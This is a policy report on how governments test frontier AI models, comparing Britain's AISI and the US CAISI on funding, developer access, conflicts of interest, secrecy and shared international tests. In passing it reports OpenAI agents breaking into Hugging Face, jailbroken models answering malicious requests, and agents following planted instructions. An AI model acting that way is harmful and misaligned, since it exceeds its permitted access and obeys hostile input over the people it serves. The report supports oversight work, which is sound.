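Test builders that earn money from the companies they test have a reason to be lenient. In September 2026 Anthropic gave evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of its own employees. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, whose AI tools it promotes to companies, and NPR found that neither firm addressed the possible conflict in its press release.

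Refusing payment only partly solves the problem. The non-profit METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares an office building with some AI company staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with company employees. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied, according to Stan. The analysis also relied on a model from the same family as those in the attack. CAISSI could not easily have paid instead, since $400,000 is 4% of its yearly budget.

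The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse so that AI developers don't choose their own auditors. Developers that opt in would pay fees into a common system, and the clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. An auditor would have less reason to please a developer that couldn't choose to rehire it. Developers could still leave the scheme, though, so the clearinghouse would need either a legal mandate or some benefit that they didn't want to lose.

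Public testing bodies can face the same conflict. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of its purposes is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, a risk that both companies' models may pose.

Access is the more serious weakness, because a test builder without it has no results. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological capabilities, cut the scope of its pre-release evaluation of an Astra model to fit the five business days it had agreed with OpenAI, but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public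 release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

CAISI also relies on voluntary access, so in the United States this objection applies to both government and outside testers. A government agency still has more leverage than a small non-profit, since its parent department can restrict exports and Congress can change the law. An outside builder under a government contract could benefit from some of that leverage if the agency arranged access and the builder only supplied the test.

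Dependence on a few developers also weakens the claim that testing is hard to disable when several organisations build the tests. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many draw on the same pool of experts, whose careers have often overlapped with those of the people they assess. If OpenAI or Anthropic shortened its testing periods, every organisation that tests its unreleased models would lose time at once. Competition among builders protects against the failure of one contractor or agency, but much less against a developer's change of policy.

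### Judging a contractor's work

A government that buys every test may lose the ability to tell good tests from bad ones. Even specialists find tests difficult to check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend, and the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are an example. An agency official who has never written such a test would probably see only the final score. The contractor has little reason to point out its own mistakes, or to report that a test it is still paid to maintain has become saturated.

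In Fenkell's view, Scale can build the tests, but the government must analyse the results and decide on policy. Analysing the results is more work than it may seem, because an analyst can't interpret a score of 67% without knowing which questions the model missed, whether the marking was sound and how the human participants were chosen. The agency would need enough people to re-mark a sample of answers, read transcripts and write some questions of its own for comparison.

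AISI comes close to this arrangement. It hires outside help but also writes and runs tests itself, so its staff could find and explain the flaw in Zero Energy. CAISI would need similar skills to supervise a research centre, Scale or a market of licensed verifiers.

Ownership of the test matters as much as staff. If the contract gives the agency the questions, the human baseline data and the scoring software, it can hire another builder when the first one fails or raises its price. Otherwise, the agency has to start again with a new test and can't compare new models with older ones.

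## The case for a large dedicated institute and shared international tests

An agency with enough experts to check a contractor's tests could also write its own. AISI, with about 200 staff, writes tests on a larger scale than any other government body.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, AISI's founding document, argues that developers' own safety research has no common standard of quality, and that only governments can run national-security evaluations because these require very sensitive knowledge. A security agency could set a common standard and run these evaluations, so the main arguments for a dedicated institute are size and specialisation.

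A large institute has an advantage because tests cost about the same to maintain whatever the agency's size. In the earlier example, keeping a small portfolio of tests current cost about $5.1 million a year if every test lasted six months, which is about 6% of AISI's budget but half of CAISSI's. A large institute can also afford longer test runs. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

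In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), used history to argue for expert state bodies. He said early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them until it created an inspectorate in 1833. But AISI, unlike the factory inspectorate, has no law to enforce.

### How AISI is organised

AISI is part of a government department and has no separate legal existence. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it in 2025 as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that in summer 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

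A director and a chief research officer lead the AI Security Institute as equals. The director handles policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer handles the science, according to *Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advertisement from the institute. The institute has more than 100 technical staff.

The advertisement offered the director between £100,000 and £162,500 a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with recruiting top technical people into government even though it pays less than private companies. Special hiring rules have helped, because British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in open competition, while AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying.

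In 2024 AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, "Class Approvals", which let AISI appoint a limited number of people without open competition if the jobs and the selection process meet agreed conditions, such as technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitors these appointments and publishes the senior ones. It later raised the limit and offered the same approach to other organisations. Such exceptions are meant for fixed periods, so they help AISI hire people more than they help it keep them. Vetting and nationality rules can also reduce the number of eligible candidates. The director has to pass a security check, and American isn't among the nationalities listed as eligible for the post.

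AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Sharing the software makes it easier for one institute to run a test that another has written. AISI can still keep its test questions private.

The institute also funds outside work, though its best-known grants pay for research rather than new tests. Its first Challenge Fund offered £5 million for work on questions such as how to prevent misuse, with up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams, but AISI runs it with a coalition, so some of that money may come from partners. AISI has used contractors such as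 SpecterOps to help build tests.

AISI relies on the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, for knowledge of real attackers. Besides reviewing the design of Zero Energy, the NCSC has a joint research programme with AISI on secure computing for AI. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* says the programme will develop ways to protect model weights and other sensitive assets. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the two bodies are also due to work with the culture and digital department on containing AI agents that get out of control. AISI borrows expertise much as CAISSI does, but it has more staff of its own to turn that expertise into tests.

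### Budget

AISI had £66 million for the financial year 2025–26. DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year for the next four years "to maintain current operations", but warned that actual spending may differ from such figures. A flat budget will buy less each year as prices rise, while harder tests take longer to build and run. Computing power is less of a constraint, because AISI has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion.

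Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ because they use different funding figures for both agencies. At about $1.34 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is $88 million, almost six times the $15 million that Transformer counts for CAISSI, which includes half of a two-year loan. The later AISI figure of £60 million is $80 million, eight times the $10 million that CAISSI receives without the loan. The second ratio is the better guide to long-term funding because the loan will end.

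### Results

In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) credited AISI with securing access agreements with the major developers, but an agreement only makes testing possible. The vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic credited to AISI in their reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable are better evidence, because the developers had no obvious reason to invent flaws in their own products. No vulnerabilities were credited to CAISSI, but this is weaker evidence because the centre may have found problems that the developers didn't publish.

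AISI has also published results quickly enough for the government to use them. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* notes that AISI published its cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement. Two days later the government sent an open letter to British business leaders. AISI could move this fast because its cyber range, The Last Ones, was ready before the model arrived.

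AISI had already said publicly in its trends report that models were passing expert baselines in biology, chemistry and hacking. None of this shows how many attacks AISI has prevented, or whether a smaller body with the same access would have found the same flaws.

Parliament has few measures for judging the institute. The overview of DSIT's last annual report places AISI under the goal of "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the share of adults who come across potentially harmful material online. That figure doesn't measure anything about AISI's tests.

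Members of Parliament have had trouble questioning the institute. On 7 September 2026 Byrne (2026), the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when members would be away. Byrne wanted evidence on AI and the workforce, so the dispute isn't about the quality of AISI's tests. But a body that chooses which results to publish should answer Parliament's questions promptly.

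### Access without legal power

AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and this has caused problems from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the Commons science committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused, since companies had agreed to such tests at a summit the previous November.

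Ministers have preferred to rely on developers' goodwill. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark, a technology minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems where people use them (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Another minister told the House of Lords that AISI has early access because developers respect it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

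In 2026, goodwill between AISI and the companies was not enough to guarantee AISI access to their models, because the American government could intervene. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

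Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports the official explanation that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, cited that test as evidence that the institute still had access to important models.

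AISI regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, and in November it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The interruption was short, but it left lasting uncertainty about future access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan's warning that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

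A British law could solve part of this problem by requiring any company that sells a model in Britain to submit it for testing, much as the EU can demand access to models under the AI Act. This would work against a reluctant company but would be much less effective against an American export order, since the company would have to break one country's law to obey the other's, and the American authorities can reach it more easily. Narayan promised in October to legislate wherever necessary. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the government's plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

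### Control by ministers

Ministers can change AISI's purpose without passing a law. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards security. The change was less drastic than the new name suggests. In his letter to Parliament, Kyle still warned that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and AISI still lists the manipulation of people and the resilience of society among its research subjects. A future minister could make deeper changes in the same way.

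The move out of DSIT carried the more practical risks of delay and losing staff. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, said such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Jade Leung, who helped found AISI, gave up her full-time post as its chief technology officer at the end of September but stayed on as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason, so her change of role isn't evidence for Hogarth's warning.

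AISI kept working through all this and completed its Zero Energy tests in November. Its new home may help, because it is closer to the prime minister. But a large institute concentrates a country's testing in one place, so a bad decision by one minister can disrupt all of it.

### Why countries might pool their tests

Sharing tests with other countries is one way to limit that risk, and it would also save money. Suppose ten governments each maintained the example portfolio at $5.1 million a year. If they split the $4.0 million cost of replacing tests but still ran the tests separately, each would pay about $1.5 million a year. Real savings would be smaller, because the partners would have to agree on what to build and adapt the tests to their own computers.

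Pooling work across countries would bring in skills that no single institute has. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, and native speakers can best write and mark tests for this. Countries could also divide the work, with one maintaining cyber ranges and another writing biology questions.

A partner with a copy of the tests could keep testing when one country's programme stops. When AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests in 2026, a partner with the same ranges, the software to run them and trained staff could have continued, while one with only a stored copy of the test material would have needed much longer to take over.

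Shared tests could ease AISI's access problem. When the White House asked companies to withhold their models, AISI could in principle have sent its tests to CAISSI and received the scores, but it would have had to trust CAISSI to run them properly and report the results in full.

Sharing tests also carries risks. If ten countries use one test, they all inherit its mistakes, such as the router error in Zero Energy. Each extra copy also makes a leak more likely. If all ten hold copies and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking the test in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Partners can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by keeping some tests of their own, and the risk of leaks by giving full copies to only two or three members.

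### The international network

Governments already have a forum for this work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain became the network's coordinator around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

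The network held its first joint test in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. It aimed to find a better common way to test models in many languages. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, with contributions from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea.

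The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Agents are harder to test consistently because results can depend on which tools and how many steps they are given. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). AISI doesn't name the United States, a network member, among the participants.

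These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and so far they have mainly produced shared guidance. After the San Diego meeting, NIST reported a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations that matched much of CAISI's draft guidance. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which includes advice on running an evaluation, tracking its results and finding faults in it. Common methods make scores from different countries easier to compare, but they don't give any member a backup set of questions about weapons or oblige other members to maintain a test when its builder stops.

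### Why states hold tests back

A good test can itself be dangerous, because a set of questions about making a weapon, with guidance on correct answers, could help someone make one. A test based on intelligence may also reveal what a government knows and how it found out. Once another country has a copy, the original owner can no longer control who sees it. The network's ten members don't all share secrets with each other, so material safe enough for all of them will usually leave out the most sensitive subjects.

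Political interests add to the difficulty. In February 2026 NIST said that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as good measurement. In September Burnham proposed a single set of global principles and standards for AI, and President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A shared test requires much less agreement than shared regulation because each country can decide what to do with the score. But a government that wants its own agencies to see new models first may also want to keep its best tests to itself.

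Countries can cooperate without sharing their test questions. One institute can run its secret test on a model and give the others only the score, which protects the material but leaves them unable to check the scoring or take over if the programme ends. Close allies can share more. CAISSI and AISI have agreed to share research and model testing, and they assessed Kimi K3 together. The wider network could share methods and less sensitive tests, while pairs of allies exchanged complete copies of the dangerous ones. This would save less than pooling all the tests, but one trusted partner is enough to provide a spare copy.

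## Whether secret tests can be checked and trusted

When a government tests AI in secret, its citizens, Congress and most companies have to trust it, as does any ally that receives only a score. Supporters of secrecy accept this because a published test soon stops working and may help an attacker. Critics reply that nobody outside the government can tell whether a secret test is accurate or fairly applied.

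### The argument for secrecy

One reason to hide a test is to prevent contamination. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that DualChem's questions are secret because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 gives this argument some support. DeepSeek had reported that the model was close to the leading American ones, but CAISI found weaker results on some tests that DeepSeek had left out, including PortBench, a held-out test of software engineering. DeepSeek may have trained on the public tests or reported only the ones that suited it, and a tester with its own hidden questions guards against both.

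Questions about weapons are also dangerous in themselves. Although an agency can replace a test that has leaked into training data, it can't take back a published method for making a weapon. This is a permanent reason to keep the questions and answers secret, but not the rules of the programme.

Publishing a test can reveal what a government fears and what it can detect. Merve Hickok, who criticises Executive Order 14409 in Tech Policy Press, accepts that classifying the cyber benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can spot. If the threshold were public, a developer could also tune a model to score just below it.

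The Defense Department has applied similar reasoning to ordinary weapons. Its testing office removed years of public reports from its website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. Reports that are harmless individually may be harmful together, but the same is true of most public records, so the argument sets no obvious limit on what officials can withhold.

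Cryptography offers a good argument for publishing a test's method but a poor one for publishing its questions. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that cryptography settled decades ago whether secret tests can be trusted. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust NIST's newest standards because it developed them in the open. But cryptographers keep the key secret, and a test question is more like a key, since it loses its value once the other side has it.

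### What a government can hide

A government can decide separately whether to hide the questions, the method, the threshold, the results and the fact that a test took place.

| What is secret | What secrecy protects | Position in the US cyber programme |
|---|---|---|
| The questions or tasks | The test's value, and the public if the material is hazardous | Classified |
| The method of running and scoring | Clues about what agencies can detect | Classified |
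| The threshold | The government's view of what is dangerous; also prevents tuning | Classified, but agencies may share it with developers and researchers |
| The results | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet | No duty to publish |
| The fact that a test took place | A company's plans for an unreleased model | No duty to disclose |

Developers can disclose some of this secret information themselves. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". His comments disclosed that a review took place, but not its results.

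The programme's rules are a different kind of secret from its test questions, because they govern how the government treats companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The non-profit Protect Democracy makes the same distinction in its lawsuit over the rules. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for access to models, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. Even a complete victory in court would therefore not help the public judge whether the test questions are any good.

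### The argument for openness

Outsiders can challenge a government test only if its results are published. In May CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months and that China was falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. The two measures combine different tests, so neither refutes the other. But if CAISI's report had been classified, readers couldn't have compared them and seen that its conclusion depended on how it measured the gap.

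Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats companies alike. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with its June order restricting two models. At first, only "trusted partners" chosen by the government regained access to one of them, Mythos 5. Protect Democracy says officials disclosed neither the partners' names nor the reasons for choosing them. The public therefore can't judge whether the government chose them for security reasons or out of favouritism. Allen (2026) adds in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before.

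These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and they don't show that any company escaped a test it should have taken. But vague rules would make such favours easy to hide. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term.

Secrecy also makes test results harder to compare. CAISSI and AISI could place Kimi K3 on a scale with earlier models partly because CAISSI had already published how the scale works. If two agencies give a company different scores from secret tests, the company can't tell whether the difference comes from its model or from the tests.

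Secrecy may also discourage companies from joining a voluntary programme. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings would stay away from government review because they knew too little about it. Outside researchers studying how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face also don't know whether the government's review looks for the same failure.

### How publication stopped in 2026

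Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the three testing agreements that the Commerce Department announced on 5 May a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. By 11 May the announcement had been replaced, Reuters found, first by an error message and later by a redirect to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House gave Reuters an immediate explanation.

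White House officials had told CAISSI to take the page down while they finished the executive order, according to a June Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The deletion hid little, because the press had already reported the page's contents abroad. In Turkey, Cumhuriyet's *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak* had given the number of evaluations CAISSI had completed.

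The same Journal report, published on 9 June, said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the new executive order into effect. CAISSI kept testing internally. Some officials thought Cairncross was trying to gain more control over testing, and that the order gave a new group work CAISSI was already doing. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow it to withhold dangerous details.

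On 3 August a White House official said that the framework for reviewing models before release was complete, but wouldn't describe it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that just because the details were unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day, but didn't let them scan or photograph the final document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody else would get the details. Axios learned in September that the framework contained no process for publicly reporting incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

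People who agree on little else criticized the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had objected to the Biden administration's approach as burdensome, expected this one to be worse.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September and later narrowed its request. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's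 list of them:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal discussion |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal discussion |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential business information |

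The exemption for national security normally applies only to properly classified information, but in August the White House had described the framework as unclassified. If the exemption is valid, someone must have classified at least part of the document. The exemption for internal discussion mainly protects advice that officials receive before they decide. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". According to the letter, disclosure could gravely damage national security. A court would have to weigh these claims, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

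The list itself shows that the government was clearing partners for early access by 25 June, more than a month before it finished the framework. The record the list cites on the programme's legal authority is the draft of the order the president later signed.

Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying the framework is still evolving. This is a weak reason, since agencies often publish rules and revise them later. The business exemption is more persuasive, because the government says it drew the partner names from companies' confidential customer lists. But the government could protect those names and still publish the criteria for choosing partners. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's argument that tests related to national security could contain classified information, which is a good reason to withhold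 the tests but not the procedure.

### What CAISSI published before and after June

CAISI's best-known public reports assess Chinese models and use American ones for comparison. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. When testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that agents built on that model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow planted instructions that diverted them from their task. A business choosing a model could use these findings immediately.

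In a later report, NIST judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation followed on 1 May 2026.

The clear exception to the halt is the assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI and UK AISI published together on 23 July. They reported that Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Outsiders can check this part of the assessment because ExploitBench is public and Kimi K3's developer planned to release the model for download. They can't repeat the attack on The Last Ones without access to the range. In December the assessment was still among the latest items on NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page.

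The joint report covered only hacking. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISSI no longer published results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to study both and publish its findings "as appropriate".

The Associated Press's statement that CAISSI has stopped publishing research is therefore slightly too broad. Its regular series of model assessments has ended, but it has also continued to issue guidance. Even that series probably showed the public only a small part of CAISSI's work, since the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

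Choosing which results to publish creates its own bias. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 report as clear evidence that "American AI dominates". If officials publish results that suit them and withhold others, the overall picture can be misleading even when every published report is accurate.

### Closer to the White House

In November, the Associated Press described an informal reporting line from CAISSI to a White House office. Such a line is hard to check because it may leave no record of who asked for a change to a finding. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, saw a wider effort to treat model safety as a security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He thought this effort overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

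Supporters of closer ties hope these ties will bring CAISSI more influence and money. More money could help with hiring. FedScoop reports that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has told Congress that government struggles to recruit testers who could easily earn more elsewhere. By November, however, CAISSI had gained neither a larger budget nor a permanent director.

Britain's experience suggests that a testing institute can be close to the head of government and still publish its findings. Transformer noted in July that AISI's chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser. AISI has since moved into the prime minister's department, and it still published the Zero Energy results, including its own mistake with the router. But ministers there could stop a report. A written rule on who may delay or change a finding would protect either institute better than distance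 from the head of government.

### Middle courses

The simplest compromise is to hide the questions but publish what the test covers, how staff ran and scored it, and how certain the result is. CAISI came close to this when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used some held-out material and committed to a list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick tests after seeing the scores. This approach protects the questions and lets outsiders dispute the choice of tests. Outsiders still can't detect a wrong answer key or a misconfigured network, because those faults are in the hidden part.

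An agency could also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions before testing starts. If it later released the questions or showed them to an auditor, the fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed them since, though not that they were good questions.

Taylor, who helped set up CAISSI and now runs an AI company, wants a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones. It would start with biodefence, child safety and the provenance of synthetic material, and federal buyers could require evidence from these tests. Anyone could rerun them, but developers could also train models on them more easily than on classified tests, so CAISSI would have to replace them often. The biodefence tests would also have to leave out the most dangerous questions.

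Outside reviewers with security clearances, perhaps from research centres that work for the government, could examine the hidden part of a test. Outsiders can learn a lot from raw records. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy notes that they published their analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, roughly six weeks after the incident. But OpenAI had invited them, and reviewers of a classified test would likewise depend on the agency for access and perhaps for pay. They would be well placed to find a broken scoring rule, but the public would have to trust their findings without being able to check them, and wouldn't see the findings at all if the agency classified the report.

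An inspector general, who audits an agency from within, could check for favouritism by comparing several companies' records to see whether the NSA applied the same threshold to each. Technical reviewers might never look at that. Congress could use its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, but Tech Policy Press points out that the executive order gives that office no role. Either would probably need outside help to judge the test itself.

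Congressional access protects secrets well, but members who learn of a problem from a classified report can't easily tell voters. In the dispute over the Pentagon's weapons reports, which Congress still receives, two Democratic lawmakers argued that public release makes sure serious faults get fixed. Access also depends on which party has the majority. Khanna gave the Commerce Department until 1 September to justify the halt to CAISI's reports, but as a member of the minority he can't compel an answer.

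Publishing after a delay works better for hacking tests than for weapons questions. Publishing a hacking test does much less harm once software makers have fixed the flaws it relies on, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. Scores can usually come out sooner than questions. Delay gives defenders time to act, but it leaves each release decision unchecked when it matters most. Protect Democracy also warns that information about the review can become outdated within weeks as new models arrive.

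A delay also needs an end date. Officials justified the June halt by saying it would last while they put the order into effect. The framework was finished by August, but the regular assessments had not resumed by November. Under a rule to publish results 90 days after a model's launch, officials who wanted more time would have to ask for it and give a reason.

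## Whether agencies can get the money, staff and legal footing

Secret and public tests both need replacing, so someone has to keep paying people to do that work. In the United States, this normally takes two decisions by Congress. An authorisation permits a programme and a level of spending, and an appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. CAISSI has an appropriation but no authorisation, and it has had only an acting director since July 2026.

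### CAISSI's money

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the year that ended in September. FedScoop reports that the centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years. A $10 million government loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, raised its budget by about half.

| Fiscal year | From Congress | From the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | – |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million |
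| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million |
| 2027 | $27–28 million requested; no final sum by late November | – |

Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the 2026 spending package set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's existing AI measurement work but only a maximum, "up to" $10 million, for CAISI. NIST could therefore legally give the centre less than $10 million.

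The president requested much more for 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the centre's requested total at $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $28 million because it includes an adjustment of about $0.9 million for existing costs. About $5 million of the increase was for research on frontier models and publishing evaluations of them. The administration made the request in April, two months before it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

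The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and House appropriators proposed slightly less, $725.4 million. A bigger CAISSI would then compete for money inside a shrinking agency. The House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) went to the full House in May, and the Senate committee's version followed in November. According to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, Congress still hadn't agreed on overall spending totals late that month, and the White House was asking for exemptions from the next stopgap funding bill.

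### What stopgaps and loans do to a test

When Congress misses its budget deadline, a stopgap bill normally lets agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate but not start new projects. For CAISI that means $10 million a year, without the loan that brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million. Unless some of the loan is left over, the centre has about a third less to spend than it had in September.

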